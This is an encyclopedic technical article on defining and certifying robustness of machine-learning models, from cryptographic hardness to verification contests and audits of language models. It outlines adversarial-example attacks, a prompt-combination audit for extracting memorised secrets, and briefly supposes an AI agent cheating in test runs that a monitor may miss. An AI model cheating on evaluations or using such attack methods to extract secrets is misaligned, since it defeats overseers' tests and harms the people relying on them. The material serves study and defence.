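# Robustness defined by how hard failures are to find

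## Failures, attackers and three definitions of robustness

Robustness, in computer science, is the degree to which a system keeps behaving as intended when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Since the 2010s, much of the research on it has concerned machine-learning models, which engineers train on examples instead of writing out their rules, and which can fail on inputs that look harmless to a person. Researchers use several definitions of "robust". A system may count as robust because no input makes it fail, because the inputs that do are so rare that they hardly ever come up in ordinary use, or because nobody with realistic means can find such an input, even if there are many. Cryptography, the study of codes and signatures that hold up against an opponent, has relied on the third definition for about half a century, while machine learning has mostly used the first two.

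### Systems, specifications and attackers

A system here is anything that turns an input into an output, such as an image classifier, a chatbot or a password checker. Its specification is the rule that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. A failure is an input for which the system produces an unacceptable output, and the failure set, F, contains all such inputs. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), an article from the AI company DeepMind, defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification.

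A classifier's specification is simply that the label must be correct. If h(x) is the classifier's answer on input x and c(x) is the correct answer, F is the set of every x with h(x) ≠ c(x). *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls this set the error region. A chatbot's specification is much harder to write. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked for a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, and admitted that he did not know how to write one. Every definition of robustness takes F as given, so all the definitions are vague if the specification is vague.

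An attacker is any person or process that searches for a failure. It is usually a person, but it can also be a process without intent, such as training. When engineers train one model to get high scores from another, the training tends to drift towards outputs that the scoring model wrongly rates highly. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, makes this point in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). An attacker's budget is the computation, questions to the system, time, money and knowledge available for the search.

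That knowledge depends partly on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker can see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, like the customer of a commercial chatbot. (FAR.AI's article calls the customer's position "gray box" and uses "black box" for someone with only a general idea of the design.) Weights are valuable to an attacker because, as Carlini puts it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Most training uses gradient descent, which nudges the weights, step by step, in the direction that reduces the model's error. An attacker with the weights can run the same procedure on the input and nudge it in the direction that increases the error.

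Many attacks start from a normal input and change it slightly. If the system gets the changed input wrong, that input is an adversarial example. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labels correctly with over 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, too small for a human eye to see, the classifier labels it a race car, again with over 99% confidence. The perturbation budget, r, is the largest change allowed, using a stated measure of distance. For strings of bits, the usual measure is Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ.

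Diochnos and colleagues found that researchers decided whether a system had failed on a changed input by comparing its answer with one of three things: its answer on the original input, the correct answer for the original, or the correct answer for the changed input. If "Is 7 prime?" is changed to "Is 8 prime?", a good system changes its answer from yes to no. Under either comparison with the original, this correct answer counts as a successful attack. Only the comparison with the correct answer for the changed input guarantees a real failure, and it is the one that fits the definition of F.

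### The definitions and their quantifiers

Worst-case robustness means that no failure exists anywhere in a stated set of inputs S:

> for every x in S: x ∉ F

The set S may contain all possible inputs or, more commonly, all inputs within distance r of a normal input. Proving the statement for a large network takes a lot of computation.

Distributional robustness means that the probability of failure is small when inputs come from a stated distribution D:

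> Pr[x ∈ F] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D

Computational robustness means that no attacker within a stated budget B finds a failure in the system M with more than a stated probability:

> for every attacker A with budget at most B: Pr[A(M) ∈ F] ≤ δ

Here A(M) is the input the attacker produces after working on M with the access the budget includes. The probability is over the attacker's random choices and any random choices made in producing M. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed measuring the security of machine-learning systems in a similar way.

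The formulas differ in what they quantify over. The formula for worst-case robustness covers every input, so a single failure violates it. Distributional robustness uses an average over D instead, so F may contain any inputs in regions to which D gives little weight. The formula for computational robustness covers every search method, and F may be enormous as long as no computationally feasible search finds an input in it.

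If S contains all inputs, worst-case robustness implies the other two properties with ε and δ at zero. If B is unlimited, computational robustness reduces to worst-case robustness, because an attacker who can try every input will find a failure if one exists. Computational robustness also implies distributional robustness for any D that the attacker can sample from within B. One possible attacker draws a single input from D and submits it. This attacker succeeds exactly as often as the system fails under D, so that failure rate cannot exceed δ. An attacker who can draw k inputs within B and recognise a failure succeeds roughly k times as often, which lowers the bound on the failure rate to about δ/k. Carlini uses the same reasoning to recommend adversarial testing even to people who worry only about accidents, since a failure that a determined adversary cannot cause will not happen by chance.

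Failures that random testing rarely finds can still be easy to find by deliberate search. Kohli and colleagues describe software agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people did on average. Random sampling almost never produced a maze on which the agents reliably failed, but a deliberate search found such mazes, and some were surprisingly simple. In other tests of trained agents, adversarial search took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed.

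### A model with one failing string

Suppose a model M takes 128-bit strings and behaves correctly on all of them except z, which somebody picked at random. The set of failures, F, then has one member.

M is not worst-case robust over all inputs because it fails on z, even though it behaves on the other 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings. With a perturbation budget of r positions, an input x is safe if it differs from z in more than r positions, so robustness depends on the starting input. When r = 1, all but 129 inputs are safe, but when r = 64, slightly more than half are unsafe.

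M fails with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, on uniformly random inputs. A tester who tried a billion random strings a second for the present age of the universe would have roughly one chance in a trillion of hitting z. But this figure applies only to the uniform distribution. If one user in a million knows z and types it in, M fails once in a million uses.

How hard z is to find depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose first that the weights contain z in plain form, and the model misbehaves if the input equals z. A white-box attacker can then read z directly from the weights with little effort.

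Now suppose the weights contain only a hash of z. A hash function turns a string into a fingerprint of fixed length. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a quick way to reverse a good one. M hashes every input and misbehaves when the result matches the stored fingerprint. If the fingerprint is 256 bits long, the chance that some second 128-bit string shares it is about 2⁻¹²⁸. The white-box attacker can now see how the failure works but still does not know z. On an ordinary computer, the best known approach is to hash one string after another, which takes about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average. The attacker can make these attempts in private, on any hardware they choose.

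A black-box attacker also needs about 2¹²⁷ guesses, since each wrong guess rules out only one string and gives no hint about the rest. If M also returned a score that rose with every bit the input had in common with z, the attacker could flip the bits one at a time, keep each flip that raised the score, and find z within 129 queries. The search would go from infeasible to easy, even though F and the failure rate under random inputs would be unchanged. Ordinary neural networks provide many hints of this kind, which gradient descent exploits.

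Someone who has been told z needs only one attempt. This is a problem for the definition, because "every attacker" includes the short, fast program that prints z, and that program exists whether or not anybody has written it. If the budget limited only computation, M would fail the test at any budget worth considering. Cryptographers avoid this problem by defining security as a game in which they fix the attacker's program before drawing the secret, so no program can have the secret built in. For a model already in use, the secret has been drawn, so robustness depends on what attackers know, and a leak can suddenly end it.

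### What the hardness rests on

No discovery can change the black-box figure of 2¹²⁷, because it follows from arithmetic. The hash figure is also 2¹²⁷, but it depends on the assumption that nobody will find a shortcut.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of its steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is eventually much faster. At n = 128, n³ is about two million, while 2ⁿ is the number of strings in the example. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some algorithm can at least check a proposed solution for a "yes" in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula satisfies all its clauses, each of the form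 "this or that or the other". Finding such an assignment seems to be hard, though checking one is easy.

When the specification is easy to check, an attacker can test any input x by running the model on it and seeing whether the output breaks the rule. If P equalled NP, a white-box attacker could efficiently find failures of reasonable length wherever they existed, and could also invert hashes. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes a parallel observation about mathematics in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity: if P = NP, one could efficiently find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. Whether P equals NP is still unknown, so a claim that white-box attackers with polynomial budgets cannot find existing, easily checked failures needs a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that no efficient algorithm solves a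 certain problem.

Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), reprints notes he wrote two years earlier on why people held several such beliefs. The recurring reason was that many people had looked for a fast algorithm and failed, which he did not count as mathematical evidence. There was a better reason to believe P ≠ NP, which was that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. The other beliefs had no such support, and three of them were refuted in October 2026. Anthropic's AI improved on the supposed limits for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and for finding all the shortest paths in a network. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time 2 to the power cn for some constant c > 0. That also refuted a stronger form of the hypothesis. Fortnow had written in Computational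 Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident of the stronger form, though nobody was likely to disprove it soon.

None of this made 3-SAT easy. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the new algorithm grows like n·log log n/√(log n). That eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, but the running time is still nowhere near polynomial, and he expects the algorithm never to beat the programs people already use. Whether an attack fits within a budget B depends on the actual number of operations. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports an extreme case, a new quantum attack on two encryption and signature standards that would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations and that nobody will ever run in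 that form.

Most cryptography is built on one-way functions. Such a function f is easy to compute, but given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to the same value. The existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which implies only that some instances of a problem are hard. With a one-way function, anyone can generate hard instances with known solutions by picking x at random and computing f(x). The hash in the example is a practical candidate for a one-way function.

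*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes digital signatures, which cryptographers can build from one-way functions. The signer produces signatures with a private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. An attacker with limited computation who knows the public key and has seen signatures on some messages still cannot sign a new one. Web browsers depend on this to confirm that a site is authentic. Yet a valid signature exists for every message, including messages the signer would never approve, and an attacker with unlimited computation would find it by exhaustive search. A signature scheme therefore has a huge failure set, and its security depends entirely on the attacker's computation being limited.

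That security can also be lost. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that no production system was using. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described the flaws as lying in the underlying mathematics, where they had always been. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) adds that neither the companies nor the US government named the affected algorithms. The failure sets of those systems had not changed, but the failures had become easier to find.

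### Why the choice matters for large models

A large language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all. Carlini's round figures are a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and prompts 1,000 tokens long, which give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ caused a failure, there would still be 10⁴⁹⁰⁰ failures. An attacker needs to find only one of these, while no test could enumerate them all.

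In some simple settings, failures also provably lie close to most inputs. Diochnos and colleagues proved that if inputs are uniform over n-bit strings and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, at least half of all inputs are within 1.52√n bit changes of a failure, which is 17 bits for 128-bit strings. They point out that the theorem does not cover images or speech, whose distributions nobody can write down. The evidence for those is empirical, and robustness has been poor. FAR.AI's best guess in 2023 was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every machine-learning system then in use on a non-trivial task.

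If every large model almost certainly has failures, then almost certainly none meets the standard of worst-case robustness over all inputs, so that standard can't be used to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The failure rate under ordinary use can, but it stops being informative once somebody chooses inputs deliberately. Real attackers do this, though with limited money, time and ideas. FAR.AI's article compares machine-learning systems with operating systems, which almost certainly still contain flaws that would let a stranger take full control remotely. When the article appeared, most attackers couldn't find such a flaw, but breaking a machine-learning system was often "alarmingly easy". The two are equally insecure by the worst-case standard, but they differ in computational robustness, which takes into account whether an attacker with a given budget can find a failure.

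The weakness of this definition is that a failed attack proves little. Kohli and colleagues recall that many image classifiers looked robust against weak attacks and then got essentially nothing right under stronger ones. In an example Carlini gives from a leading security conference, the attack used to test a defence had, oddly, raised the classifier's accuracy. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

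## Worst-case robustness and what it takes to certify it

A proof that a set of inputs contains no failures guarantees that no attacker, however capable, can find one there, which a failed attack cannot guarantee. Researchers can produce such proofs for many neural networks, but the sets are usually small regions around particular inputs, and the percentages they publish are averages over many such regions.

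### Adversarial risk is partly an average

The usual measure is adversarial risk. For an input x drawn from a distribution D and a perturbation budget r (which most papers write as ε), it is the probability that some permitted change leads to a failure:

> Pr[some x′ within distance r of x lies in F], for x drawn from D

At r = 0 this is the ordinary failure rate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) uses the complementary figure, robust accuracy, which is the probability that a classifier labels x correctly and gives the same label to everything within distance r. Researchers estimate it on a finite set of test inputs and count only those proven to meet both conditions. The result, certified accuracy, can understate robustness because some inputs without a proof may also meet them.

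Adversarial risk takes the worst case over the neighbourhood of each x and then averages over x. A low value is reassuring if the attacker has to start from an input drawn from D, such as a photograph of a real road sign. It is much less reassuring if the attacker can choose the starting point. For example, the model M fails only on the string z. With r = 1 and uniformly random inputs, its adversarial risk is 129/2¹²⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁷, but anyone who knows z can make it fail.

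Engineers sometimes ask for a proof over a whole domain. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such benchmark, in which a safety condition on a control system must hold in every state within stated bounds. Each state consists of two to six numbers, and the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. Most of the contest's other benchmarks cover only a small region around a data point or only part of the state space.

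### Exact verification

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set S and a specification, and searches for either a proof or a counterexample. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) formulates this task as an optimisation problem. For a classifier, the problem is to find the maximum over S of the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. If this maximum is below zero for every wrong label, S contains no failure.

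Finding a network's exact maximum output over a set of inputs is hard, so verifiers first compute an upper bound. Suppose a tiny network takes one number x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that bounds them separately gets an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the specification. It then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. If x is below 0, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. The output is therefore at most 1 in both cases, which proves the specification.

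Exactly verifying a network with k uncertain ReLUs may require checking up to 2ᵏ cases, and no known method always avoids this kind of growth. Brau and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that exact verification of ReLU networks (strictly, the search for a counterexample) is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every other problem in NP translates into it efficiently. A fast verifier for all such networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

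Practical verifiers have still improved a great deal. In 2018, exact methods handled networks with a few hundred hidden units, according to Dvijotham and colleagues. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), counted eight teams in that year's contest, and the 2026 contest lists thirteen programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

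These scores depend heavily on what the organisers ask. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 questions let the attacker change only one pixel. The contest also includes two vision transformers, which are similar in design to the networks behind chatbots. To make verification feasible, their proposers cut them down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and let each pixel value change by no more than 1/255 of the brightness range.

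The best verification program, α,β-CROWN, sometimes fails to reach an answer even on networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for 60,000 robustness questions about six such classifiers. With up to 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 unanswered.

### Certificates from the classifier itself

Building the classifier so that a proof of robustness comes with every answer takes less computation. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance t never moves its output by more than L·t. If the function that computes the label scores has Lipschitz constant L, and the highest score leads the second highest by g, then no input change of Euclidean length below g/(√2·L) can alter the label. Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. The factor of √2 is needed because a change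 can lower the highest score and raise another at the same time.

A large lead guarantees little robustness if L is unknown or large. On one small image, Brau and colleagues measured a lead of 10.2 for an ordinary network, and a change of length 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A network built to have a small L had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with L = 1 from operations such as rotations, which preserve distances, and scaled them to two billion parameters.

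The table gives certified accuracy on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). A "per value" limit caps the change to each colour value separately, and a "total" limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. Colour values run from 0 to 1.

| Images | Change allowed | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Source |
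|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 in total | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 36/255 in total | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 1 in total | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

A change of length 1 is small. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change of that length spread evenly over them alters each by 0.0026, less than one of the 255 steps in brightness. The attack that made a classifier label a sloth as a race car changed each value by up to 0.0078. At this image size, that can add up to a length of about 3, well outside the certified region.

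Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change of Euclidean length less than

> R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

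Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, about 1.16.

The formula follows from a Lipschitz property that the noise creates. As Brau and colleagues explain, moving the input by t changes Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability by at most t/σ, for any underlying classifier. In the example, moving the input by 1.16 can at most lower the winner's value from 2.33 to 0 and raise the rival's from −2.33 to 0. Both labels would then have probability one half, so the rival can win only beyond that distance.

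Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the certifier uses samples to estimate a conservative lower bound. This makes the guarantee probabilistic, and it takes a lot of computation. If σ = 0.5 and every noisy copy gets the same label, the largest radius the certifier can certify at 99.9% confidence is about 1.23 with 1,000 copies and only about 1.91 with 100,000. A larger σ would increase the radius but also make the image harder to recognise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

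*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) counts smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the strongest certification methods for changes measured by Euclidean distance. Neither has carried over well to language models. Attention, which a transformer uses to combine information across its input, multiplies the input by itself and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for image networks, though they cite a Lipschitz method for text that measures its radius in edits.

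All these proofs also depend on the software that produces them. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier labelled 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. In the 2026 contest, the organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed program as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

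### When nearby failures must exist

Certification can also fail because failures do exist near the input. For some distributions, every classifier with a nonzero error rate has failures close to most inputs. This is due to concentration of measure, which means that a quantity that depends only a little on each of many independent variables is almost always close to its average.

Suppose inputs are uniform over n-bit strings and the classifier is wrong on a fraction p of them. Let d(x) be the number of bits that an attacker must flip to get from x to the nearest failure. Flipping one bit of x changes d by at most 1. Write μ for the average of d. By a standard result, McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that d falls below its average by μ or more is at most exp(−2μ²/n). But d is zero on the failures themselves, which have probability p. So p ≤ exp(−2μ²/n), and therefore

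> μ ≤ √(n · ln(1/p) / 2)

For p = 1% the bound is 1.52√n, which matches Diochnos and colleagues' figure. Applying the inequality in the other direction puts all but 1% of inputs within about 3.03√n flips. That is 34 bits, or 27%, of a 128-bit string, but only 0.3% of a million-bit string.

Gaussian inputs behave similarly. If a classifier fails on 1% of them, at least half lie within 2.33σ of a failure, however many dimensions there are, while the typical length of an input grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. The smoothing example also gave 2.33, because the two results come from closely related inequalities. The one used in smoothing gives a minimum distance that an attacker must move, while this one gives a maximum distance to the nearest failure for at least half the inputs.

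It is doubtful how far this applies to real data. Photographs are not random strings, and they may fall into well-separated clusters. A classifier could then make all its mistakes inside one isolated cluster, far from every other image. The theorem also measures distance only by the number of flipped bits, and flipping 17 bits out of 128 may turn an input into something quite different. The proof shows that a nearby failure exists but not how to find it, although researchers have derived polynomial-time attacks from concentration for some distributions. Poor certified accuracy on photographs therefore doesn't show that robust image classifiers are impossible, because people may just not have found out how to build them.

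### Checking a leak and certifying that there is none

For a language model, the natural set of inputs is a range of permitted prompts instead of a ball around an image. Feng and Stiller (2026) work out how hard certification is for this case in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. They fix the permitted prompts, the model's rule for choosing its output, and a test program that recognises a leaked secret. A failure is a permitted prompt whose output the program flags.

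Checking a proposed leak is easy, since it only requires running the model on the prompt and applying the test. Deciding whether any leaking prompt exists is NP-complete. The proof starts from an arbitrary 3-SAT formula and builds a model that prints the secret if the prompt spells out a satisfying assignment and something harmless otherwise. A leaking prompt therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The model can be very shallow, since a two-layer circuit with some simple handling of input and output is enough.

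Certifying that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether the model is safe on every permitted prompt, and a leaking prompt is a short proof that it isn't. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no proof system gives every "yes" answer a short, quickly checkable proof. A developer with unlimited computing power might therefore establish that a model is safe and still have no short proof to give a regulator.

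Randomness makes exact certification harder still. Chatbots usually pick each token at random from a list of likely ones, so a prompt may leak only some of the time. Deciding whether it leaks with probability above, say, 10% may require counting how many of an exponential number of random sequences end in a leak. If the model makes only one random choice, at the very end and from a table it has already computed, no such counting is needed and certification is again in co-NP. Allowing some slack around the cutoff also helps, because a tester can then judge a given prompt by running it repeatedly.

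Certification is tractable for some restricted models. Suppose the outputs of the early layers depend only on short windows of text, one attention head then averages over the whole prompt, and the sign of the result determines a two-way output. The weighted average is a fraction A/B, where A and B are each sums of contributions from individual positions. Because B is positive, β + A/B exceeds zero, for any constant β, exactly when βB + A does. This second expression is also a sum over positions, so an algorithm can maximise it by working through the prompt from left to right. This takes polynomial time if the windows grow no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. With two successive layers that each attend to the whole prompt, certification is co-NP-complete again, even with one head per layer.

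Ordinary language models have many such layers, so they fall outside the tractable class. A particular model may still be feasible to certify, because completeness concerns the hardest models anyone could construct. Feng and Stiller also derived a lower bound on running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis has since been disproved, so the bound is no longer established, but the completeness theorems don't depend on the hypothesis.

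A developer can also avoid analysing the model by having a trusted filter run the test program on every output and replace whatever it flags. No flagged output can then reach the user, but the guarantee covers only leaks that the test program can detect.

### An audit with a known answer

Feng and Stiller also measured how much a limited search misses. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorise invented 16-character secrets and to refuse several kinds of request for them. For each secret they wrote 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four features: the role the user claims, the request, the output format and the pressure applied. They ran all 4,096 prompts on each of 48 pairs of a secret and a fine-tuned model, always taking the model's most likely next token.

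Thirty of the 48 pairs leaked on at least one prompt. For the other 18, the complete run certifies worst-case robustness, but only over those 4,096 prompts and that way of running the model. When the researchers processed the prompts in batches of eight, tiny numerical differences altered some outputs, and a 31st pair leaked.

With the complete answers, they could calculate what a smaller audit would have found. An auditor who tries a random 256 of the 4,096 prompts would, on average, find no leak in 41% of the 30 leaking pairs. Most of these misses come from 13 pairs that leak on seven prompts or fewer. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor has a 94% chance of missing it with 256 prompts and would have to try 3,892 for a 95% chance of finding it. After 256 clean results, the 95% upper confidence bound is still 46 leaking prompts.

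A selection rule that favoured prompts sharing features with leaks already found typically uncovered 28% of a pair's leaking prompts, against 6% for random choice. But it did not help auditors detect more of the leaking pairs. It still missed about 43% of them, because it had no leaks to guide its choices until it found the first one. Real attackers may get other hints, such as a partly correct answer, so these percentages do not measure how hard the secrets are to extract. They do show that a clean audit of 6% of a small domain establishes little about the rest.

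### Attackers who ignore the certified set

The main objection to certificates is that attackers have no reason to stay inside the certified set. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that today's certificates may amount to "security theater". A classifier certified against small changes in pixel values may still fail if somebody rotates the picture. The certificate also shows only that the label is stable, so if an attacker submits an image that the classifier already mislabels, the system may certify the wrong label. Publishing the certified radius can also help attackers, because they then know not to search within it.

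A narrow certificate still holds for everything it covers. Cullen and colleagues accept that if an attacker is confined to changes within the certified distance, the answer will not change. More computing power, a better attack algorithm or a full copy of the weights would not help the attacker. Ordinary defences lack this guarantee. Brau and colleagues cite a network that keeps 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under known attacks. That is far above the certified figures for comparable changes, but a new attack could lower it.

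I find neither side wrong about the mathematics; they differ over which inputs an attacker can supply.

A certificate's usefulness depends on whether anything outside the model keeps inputs within the certified set. If a controller's inputs are a few sensor readings with physical limits, a proof over every state within those limits covers everything that working sensors can report. An attacker who writes the whole prompt to a chatbot faces no such limit. If a certificate covers only a few edits to one prompt, the attacker can start from a different prompt.

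Standards can go wrong by not naming a set of inputs. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examines the European Union's AI Act, which requires an "appropriate level" of robustness in high-risk systems but gives no metrics or thresholds and leaves the details to technical standards. The one international robustness standard that the EU had adopted, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, describes robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances". Read literally, this is worst-case robustness over all inputs, which large language models almost certainly lack. The paper recommends that standards for each field of use state which aspect of performance must stay stable, against which disturbances, and how much deviation is tolerable. A verifier needs the same information, in the form of a specification and a set of inputs, before it can start.

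## Failure rates under a stated distribution of inputs

When a model is too large to verify, testers can still estimate how often it fails on inputs of a stated kind. Its failure probability under a distribution D is

> p = Pr[x ∈ F], for x drawn from D

and distributional robustness requires p ≤ ε. To estimate p, a tester needs a rule that recognises failures automatically. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use a function C that returns 1 for an unacceptable output and 0 for any other. C can call a second model. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, when shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its reply with "yes".

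### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from D and sees no failure. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996. If p were above this bound, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. For Feng and Stiller's audit of 256 prompts out of 4,096, the formula gives an upper bound of 48 leaking prompts. The exact bound is 46, slightly lower because their auditor never tries the same prompt twice.

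A million clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate p is at most about three in a million. A service that answers a billion queries a day could then fail 3,000 times a day. The tester would need three billion clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure a day. One failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that users' queries follow D, and that C catches every failure. A tester can usually make the trials independent, but users' queries stop following D as soon as people use the system differently.

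A measured rate also holds only for the distribution D it was measured on. Suppose an AI agent cheats in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. More runs of these scenarios would make the figure more precise, but the tester still wouldn't know how often the agent cheats in a twenty-sixth. If the scenarios have equal weight, the agent could be cheating in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the others. Imperfect detection can also make the measured rate too low. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that produced them may miss cases.

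Chatbots usually answer partly at random, so each query x has its own failure probability q(x), and p is the average of q(x) over D. One answer per query gives little information about q(x). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak (a prompt written to get round safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but less safe beyond about 1,000.

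An automated judge scored these answers, and with 10,000 answers per request, even a good judge has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests whose answers were all harmless. The failure rate probably does rise with repeated sampling, but the measured size of the rise depends on how often the judge errs.

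### Robustness to most small changes

A low p under D says nothing specific about the neighbourhood of any one input. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a condition that does, called probabilistic robustness. It asks a classifier to withstand most small changes to an input instead of all of them. For an input x with correct label y, the condition is

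> Pr[h(x′) ≠ y] ≤ κ, for x′ drawn uniformly from the inputs within distance r of x

where κ is a tolerance such as 1%. With κ at zero, this is almost the worst-case condition for the same neighbourhood, except that it ignores failures with no volume. A model's overall score is the probability that an input drawn from D meets the condition.

Probabilistic robustness is easier to achieve than worst-case robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2025) restates the theoretical result that probabilistically robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary training, while adversarially robust learning can need arbitrarily many. In the high-dimensional settings the theory covers, probabilistic robustness also does not reduce accuracy on unchanged inputs. On three standard image datasets, Robey and colleagues balanced average and worst-case performance using much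 less computation than training against worst-case changes requires.

No finite sample can establish with certainty that the error rate around an image is below κ, as Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees*. For example, a tester who tries 3,000 random changes to one image and sees no error can have 95% confidence that the error rate around that image is at most 0.1%. Practical tests therefore add a second tolerance, α, for the chance that the verdict is wrong. The reported figure is then the probability that a randomly drawn image passes a test, with error rate α, for a misclassification rate below κ. Mu and Lim object that each added parameter needs its own justification and makes the result harder to interpret.

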